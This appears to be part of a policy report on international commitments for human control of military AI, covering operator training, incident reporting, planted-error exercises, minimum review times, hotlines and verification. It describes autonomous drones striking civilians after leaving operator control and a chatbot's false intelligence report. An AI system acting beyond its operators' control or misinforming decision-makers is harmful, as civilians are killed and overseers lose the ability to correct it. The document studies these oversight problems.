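The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in the Netherlands in 2023 and cover all military uses of AI. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a *Blueprint for Action*. They agreed that relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust a system's outputs. The mention of trust is unusual, since most diplomatic language about operators concerns the danger of trusting systems too much. Personnel should be able to trust outputs that deserve it, but the blueprint provides no way to measure which outputs do.

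The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced principles that included training for personnel and clear chains of command. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed. Neither the United States, which had endorsed the Seoul text, nor China signed, so the principles do not cover two of the armed forces whose use of AI matters most.

The UN General Assembly includes more states but has made less specific demands. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, in 2025, provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. These discussions include decision-support systems, which the talks on autonomous weapons mostly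 do not cover, but neither resolution sets a standard for training or checking operators.

The United States and China have made one relevant written statement, in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers the final decision but not the people and software that supply the information for it. A president could keep complete control over a launch and still act on a false warning that an analyst had copied from a chatbot. The officers who nearly boarded the Chinese ship faced a similar problem.

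Xi discussed AI with Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so neither government can show that the other has broken it. If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", and could describe someone who approves a target after checking only that the target is male.

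### The promises compared

The table shows what each text includes about operators. The Geneva entry describes the December 2025 draft because that draft had the most detailed wording on personnel.

| Text | Who needs training | In what | Who checks | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | People who use military AI or approve its use | The system's abilities and limits, to reduce automation bias | Each state, which publishes what it considers appropriate | No |
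| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Operators and the chain of command | Guidance, and the weapon's abilities and limits | Each state, through legal reviews, tests and inquiries | No; states will decide the final form after drafting |
| REAIM, Seoul 2024 | Relevant personnel | Understanding, explaining, tracing and trusting outputs | No outside body | No |
| REAIM, A Coruña 2026 | Personnel who use military AI | No detailed standard | No outside body | No |
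| General Assembly resolutions, 2024 and 2025 | Nobody specified | Nothing specified | No outside body | No |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Nobody specified | Nothing specified | Nobody | No |
| Trump-Xi talks, 2026 | Nobody specified | Nothing specified | Nobody | No written text |

States would check their own compliance under each of these texts. The Geneva draft comes closest to a real check because, under it, states "must" have ways to investigate incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. But these investigations would miss the errors that operators catch, so a government that relied on them would have the same one-sided record as the public.

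### Distrust, time and refusal

The declaration and the Geneva draft both mention automation bias, but neither mentions algorithm aversion. One likely reason is that diplomats worry about machines killing with only a person's nominal approval. Governments also already want their soldiers to use the equipment bought for them, so they need no encouragement from other states.

But a course that reduces automation bias can also lead operators to override correct advice to hold fire, as the section on training showed. A state that ran such a course would still be following the declaration's provision on automation bias. The declaration's broader call for "context-informed judgments" could cover both trusting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, but a government could still report success after measuring only one of these errors.

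The texts contain even less about operators' time and workload. The Geneva draft's limit on the number of engagements comes closest, since a weapon that may attack three targets needs less watching than one that may attack 300. By the final session, the Chair's text no longer included that limit, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore it. At the same session, Singapore cited reaction time as a reason to accept less human intervention.

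Neither the declaration nor the December draft sets a minimum time for judging a recommendation or a maximum length for the queue. A government could meet the provisions on training and interfaces and still leave its reviewers, like the six in the theory section, with far too little time to check each recommendation properly.

The declaration and the draft also provide no specific protection for an operator who refuses a machine's recommendation. The draft's responsible chain of command would help if superiors wanted to hear doubts, but superiors who wanted more targets could use it to press operators to approve them.

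## Joint measures that the evidence could support

States that cannot agree on a treaty sometimes agree on confidence-building measures, smaller steps that make misunderstandings less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement restricted some military activities in international waters and provided for notice of naval exercises.

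Two publications, both titled *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, apply this approach to AI. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) report on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held about models such as those behind chatbots. Puscas (2024), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists ten possible measures, which government delegates scored from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and likely impact. None of the ten is specifically about training or testing operators, although an earlier part of the project had identified human-machine interaction as a risk. The table therefore pairs each measure for operators with the closest option that the delegates scored.

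| Measure for operators | Closest option in Puscas's survey | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and certification standards | Expert talks on AI safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Parallel experiments | Exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Incident reports | The same exchanges, which could cover incident reporting | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Allied exercises with planted errors | Sharing good practice in AI testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
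| Minimum checks or review time | Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Hotlines | Regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The differences are small, and Puscas warns that a larger group might have answered differently. But the delegates clearly preferred dialogue over building institutions. A new UN expert group on confidence-building measures scored only 2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact.

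### Training and certification standards

A useful standard would specify what operators must be able to do, because hours of classroom training are weak evidence of skill. Two states could agree that anyone who approves strikes on a system's advice must first pass a test on that system. The test would have separate pass marks for rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice, including advice to hold fire. It would also need to be long, because luck can decide the result of a short one. With 20 wrong recommendations and a pass mark of 16, an operator who catches 80 per cent of errors in the long run would fail more than a third of the time.

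The medical and loan experiments suggest that such a test should cover the subject matter as well as the software. The Patriot shootdowns show why knowledge of the software matters too. After the first one in 2003, the US Army put launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. According to the American policy group ARI, a tactical director later ordered launchers back to ready status, intending only to prepare, and this automatically triggered the second shootdown. He either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. A test on that setting could have revealed a gap in his knowledge, but only repeated practice would help with forgetting under pressure.

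CSET has proposed certification for American units, and Bode calls for training for all military personnel who work with such systems. An international standard would be harder to write. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* describes differing legal requirements and assurance standards as a challenge for countries that develop AI together, including through AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. If the partners settled for the lowest standard that all of them could meet, the strictest partner would have an excuse to relax its own. The standard could also go out of date. Puscas mentions that critics said the reporting forms under the Biological Weapons Convention risked falling behind the science. Retesting operators after each major software update would help.

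### Parallel experiments on each state's own personnel

States could also agree on one experiment and each run it on their own soldiers. They would use the same pictures, the same share of wrong advice and the same time limits, and count how often participants followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice. Nobody can yet tell whether Israeli officers, American cadets and Australian trainees behaved differently because of who they were or because researchers gave them different tasks.

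A basic version would need few soldiers if the difference between countries were large. If two countries differed as much as the West Point cadets and the civilians did, with 8 and 18 per cent following wrong advice, each country would need about 180 trials with wrong advice to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Ninety soldiers could complete these by judging two each. Detecting a gap between 8 and 12 per cent with the same chance would take nearly 900 trials per country.

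The closest published proposals are the scientific exchanges in Puscas's list and the sharing of datasets and evaluations proposed at the workshop that Shoker and colleagues describe. Extending them to operators would be risky, because an enemy who knew which false signals fooled a country's radar crews would send those signals. States could avoid this by sharing their test methods and keeping their scores secret. Each would still learn about its own personnel, but outsiders would not learn whether the Israeli or American findings hold elsewhere. Allies might be willing to share scores as well.

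### Incident reports and near misses

A shared record of near misses would include the errors that operators caught, which public accounts mostly leave out. Each report would describe what the software recommended, what the operator could see, how much time the operator had and which check exposed the mistake. States would also need to report the total number of recommendations, or readers could not calculate how often operators fail.

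Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in a 2021 report for the Washington think tank CNAS. It would cover military uses of autonomous systems, especially in the air and at sea, and aim to reduce accidental escalation and doubt about whether a person had intended what a machine did. Shoker and colleagues use the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain to illustrate the value of studying accidents. The ship's new touchscreen controls, and the crew's confusion over their settings, contributed to the collision, which killed ten sailors. The accident report would have been useful to other navies with similar screens.

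The workshop left some difficult questions open, including what counts as an incident and why anyone would report one honestly. Other industries remove names, restrict access and have trusted third parties hold the data. These methods protect individuals and companies fairly well, but a report about a rare weapon may identify the country even if it doesn't name it. Rivals could start with incidents that the other side had already noticed, such as a drone that crossed a border by mistake, because admitting those reveals less.

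### Allied exercises with planted errors

Organisers of an allied exercise could plant errors to see how many each unit catches and what happens when one country's staff sends a mistake to another's. For example, they could insert a false finding into an American intelligence report and see whether British officers ask for the original evidence or pass the claim on.

They should also test whether people pass on their doubts. In the Vincennes case, according to Shoker and colleagues, the commander of the nearby frigate Sides correctly concluded that the aircraft was civilian, but thought the Vincennes's identification system was better than his own judgement and did not share his view. An officer from a smaller ally might be even more reluctant to contradict American software.

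Shoker and colleagues list joint table-top exercises and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, as possible measures. Puscas also recommends table-top exercises. British and Canadian personnel have already taken part in the US Air Force's DASH experiments, so allies could build on those. The main practical danger is that a false warning planted for an exercise could leak into real operations, or that a rival could see the reaction to it and think it was real. Organisers would have to mark every false item in a way that only they could see, remove it afterwards, and tell neighbouring states when the exercise was taking place. European states began giving similar notice of major military activities under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975.

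### A minimum time or a minimum check

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that they benefit little from having more than about seven. Other states could adopt the same rule or include it in a code of conduct.

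Five seconds is a very weak safeguard for most targeting. The studies that ARI cites for the figure concern drivers of automated cars and soldiers telling friend from enemy, tasks that depend mostly on sight. Deciding from phone records whether a man is a fighter takes much longer. The 20-second approvals reported from Gaza would easily satisfy the rule. The exemption might also cover Patriot batteries, although ARI uses their accidents to argue for more time. ARI itself says that oversight requires not only the delay but also training, good interfaces and commanders who want operators to question the machine.

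A minimum check would do more than a few extra seconds of review. States could require a second, independent source, an image taken since civilians might last have moved in, and a named person who has seen both. The rule could be stricter for some targets, such as houses, than for others, such as warships. This check would have helped with the outdated record that probably led to the Minab school strike, where five more seconds would have made no difference. But operators can tick boxes without examining the evidence, and an enemy may move during the check. Schuler reports that different parts of the US military use different AI systems and safety procedures, so the United States would also need a common rule of its own before it could offer one to other states.

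### Hotlines for AI errors

A hotline could let one government tell another that a drone had fired without orders, or ask whether a strange manoeuvre was deliberate. Participants in the workshop reported by Shoker and colleagues saw hotlines as a way to establish who, or what, had caused an escalation. To explain an AI incident, each government would need someone at its end who can quickly find out which mode a weapon was in and who approved its last action.

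Crisis calls also work only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, China's armed forces refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. One researcher quoted in the workshop report said that in the Chinese system "the impulse is to not be blamed for a mistake". If that is right, officers may be just as reluctant to report that their own software has failed. Shoker and colleagues add that with three major military powers, one might exploit a crisis call between the other two. A government that attacked deliberately would also have an incentive to lie and blame its software.

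### Two navies and two false warnings

Suppose two rival navies, one northern and one southern, each have a destroyer in the same strait at night. The northern ship is testing a new radar. The southern ship's software has never processed this signal before and warns that the northern ship is about to fire. The southern captain turns towards the northern ship and switches on a targeting radar. The northern ship's software then warns of an attack too. Neither captain intends to shoot first, but each has four minutes to decide whether the other intends to.

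If each crew has an 80 per cent chance of recognising its warning as false and holding fire, and the two decisions are independent, the chance that at least one ship fires is 36 per cent. If the southern navy's training raises its own crew's figure to 95 per cent, the risk falls only to 24 per cent, because the northern crew can still make the mistake. If both crews reach 95 per cent, it falls to about 10 per cent. Each navy therefore has a selfish reason to want its rival's operators to be good at spotting false alarms, which it cannot achieve by training only its own.

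| Measure | What it could change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training standard | Both crews know that unfamiliar radars confuse the software, and look for another sign of attack | A crew doubts a real warning |
| Parallel experiments | Both navies already know how often their crews accept false warnings, and have changed their procedures | Neither navy acted on the results |
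| Incident reports | The crews recognise a false alarm that another ship reported last year | The other navy kept its incident secret |
| Allied exercise | The southern crew has practised listening to doubts from an allied ship nearby | The northern crew took no part |
| Minimum check | Neither captain may fire on the software's warning alone | A self-defence exemption applies |
| Hotline | The north explains the radar test, and the south explains its turn | The call takes longer than four minutes |

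The minimum check has the strongest direct effect, but it is also the measure a frightened captain would be most likely to set aside. Notice alone might have prevented the incident, because the southern crew could have looked up the radar test if the northern navy had announced it. CNAS suggests standards for sharing information and giving notice about AI-enabled systems, and the 1972 naval agreement is an obvious model.

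A hotline would be more useful after the first shot, when the two governments had to decide whether to fire again, or in a slower crisis. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a slower crisis, the planned boarding of the Chinese ship. The Americans would probably have had time to call Beijing, but they would have had to reveal their suspicion, and they might not have believed a denial. Checking the original intelligence was the better remedy, and it worked.

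### Can outsiders verify human control?

A satellite can photograph a missile launcher, but it cannot show whether a person will judge each shot. Changing a setting may be enough to let the same weapon fire without human approval. Even after an attack, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a person approved it. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said that a lethal autonomous weapon, the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, had been used in Libya. Shoker and colleagues cite the resulting controversy as an example of how hard it is to interpret the behaviour of people and machines together.

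Inspectors could watch a drill, though a crew would take more care than usual while being observed. They could also examine the weapon's logs, which would record that somebody pressed a button and how long it took, but not whether that person was thinking. Logs would also reveal tactics and sensor performance, so states would probably release them only after a serious incident, if at all. States could more easily publish descriptions of a system's limits, but Shoker and colleagues note that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

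Some useful facts are easier to check than human control itself. Inspectors could read the operators' exam, attend an exercise and count the qualified reviewers at a headquarters. If they also knew how many targets the headquarters approved each day, they could calculate the maximum average time reviewers could have spent on each target. For the six reviewers in the theory section, that would be 1.6 minutes after the upgrade. A very short average would be strong evidence that reviewers had no chance to judge targets carefully, whatever their government claimed, but a long one would not prove that they did so.

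Existing agreements offer some precedents for this kind of openness. Miotto argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states inside and outside Europe should base AI measures on the Vienna Document. The first version of that document, in 1990, provided for on-site inspections and annual exchanges of military information. The United Service Institution of India's *Confidence-Building Measures for Responsible AI in the Military* proposes measures based on behaviour as well as capability. Measures based on behaviour seem more promising, because a rival can see whether a navy gave notice of a test without seeing its software.

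### Secrecy, speed and untested armies

States have good reasons to hide how their operators fail. ARI warns that adversaries can use jamming, deceptive inputs and corrupted training data to turn reliance on AI into a weakness. In line with this concern, delegates in Puscas's survey rated the acceptability of publishing how states review the legality of weapons at 3.0, and of paying to train reviewers at 3.3. Puscas suggests that states may be more willing to build up their ability to do reviews than to share information about their own reviews. States may therefore accept help with training operators more readily than requests for data on operators' mistakes.

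Speed is a harder obstacle, because an army that waits can lose to a faster enemy. If two armies both promise to spend at least a minute on each artillery target, either could gain by secretly spending ten seconds, and the other could not detect it. A minimum time is therefore unlikely to hold between enemies trying to destroy each other's artillery. It is more likely to hold where delay carries little risk, as in a planned strike on a building. States could begin by agreeing on a minimum for such strikes, which account for much of the danger to civilians.

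The evidence may also not apply to other countries' armed forces, because most of the military participants in the experiments came from the United States, Israel and Australia. Bode says it is unclear whether armed forces outside the West share the American and British habit of treating machines as tools under human direction. Rank may also matter, since an interface that prompts a junior analyst to challenge a recommendation could work well in an army that rewards objections but have no effect in one that punishes them. A shared standard should therefore specify the result, such as the share of planted errors that a crew must catch, and let each state decide how to reach it.

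### Limit the weapons or prepare the operators?

Some critics think all these measures put the burden on the wrong people. Bode argues that operators who control very little can still take the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. On this view, training could make matters worse by giving a government a trained operator to hold responsible. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports a warning from UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, who asked journalists whether we are going to let machines target and kill people. The UN Secretary-General calls letting machines do so a "moral red line".

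*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a case that operator training could not have prevented. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, completely beyond their operators' control. Their software had learned to seek fuel canisters and had identified some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three people who were running for shelter. Moffett calls this the first reported case of lethal autonomous weapons being used against civilians, and thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime.

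A rule against autonomous attacks on objects that civilians also use would have forbidden this mission. It would not have prevented every such death, since a drone sent to attack tanks can also miscalculate its path. It would have bound only states that accepted it, and Russia has resisted binding rules. The argument for limits is still strong here, because even a capable and willing operator could not have intervened once the drones were out of contact.

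Kahn argues, to the contrary, that the main danger comes from how people use AI and that armed forces are unusually well placed to deal with it, because they control their users' training, testing and doctrine. They may deal with it better than private companies can. Training can also begin much sooner, since a commander can add planted errors to next month's exercise, whereas governments will not decide before the end of 2028 whether the Geneva text should be binding. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most decision-support systems, including the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

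She is right about timing, but starting a course quickly does little good if the course doesn't work, and nobody has yet shown that a military AI course reduces wrongful approvals. It makes more sense to divide the problem by how much an operator can do. If a weapon will act after contact is lost, or within a few seconds, most of the protection has to come from limits on what it may attack and where. If an analyst has an hour and access to the original video, training and checks can do much more, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not apply.

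Governments disagree about whether they can pursue both confidence-building measures and a treaty. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) presents the measures as a way forward while wider negotiations are deadlocked. Puscas reports that some states insist the measures must not replace a treaty, while others treat them as a goal in themselves. Britain has argued that states would need them to put a treaty into practice. The worry about replacement is reasonable, because a government that opposes limits could point to its training programme as proof that limits are unnecessary. Supporters of a treaty could guard against this by giving the measures an expiry date or writing them into the draft treaty.

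### Could good rules make operators too trusting?

American officers said they would trust a system more if it was regulated. The extra trust is sensible if the rules make the system better, but operators may respond to the label alone, as the West Point cadets did when told an adviser was well tested. A certificate agreed by 40 governments would probably persuade operators more than one line in an experiment persuaded the cadets.

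Operators may also check a better system less closely. Suppose operators catch 70 per cent of a system's errors, and certification then cuts those errors from 100 to 60 per 1,000 recommendations. If the operators relax and catch fewer than half, more errors will get through than the 30 that did before.

The wording of the certificate could reduce this risk. *Trust by Design* (2025) defines trust as "assured reliance", backed by clear claims, evidence and accountability. A claim such as "tested on daytime video of desert roads, not approved for cities or at night" is much more useful to an operator than the word "approved" alone. ARI wants every certified military system to come with a document listing its known failures and unsuitable uses, and Shoker and colleagues want such documents to also cover the risk of over-reliance. Operators would have to see the relevant line on the screen when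 conditions changed, since few would remember it from a file.

Agreements could also make crews trust each other's navies too much. A northern captain who believes that southern ships never fire without a second check can wait, and both crews are safer as long as the southern navy keeps its promise. But if the southern navy has secretly dropped the check, the captain who waits may lose the ship.
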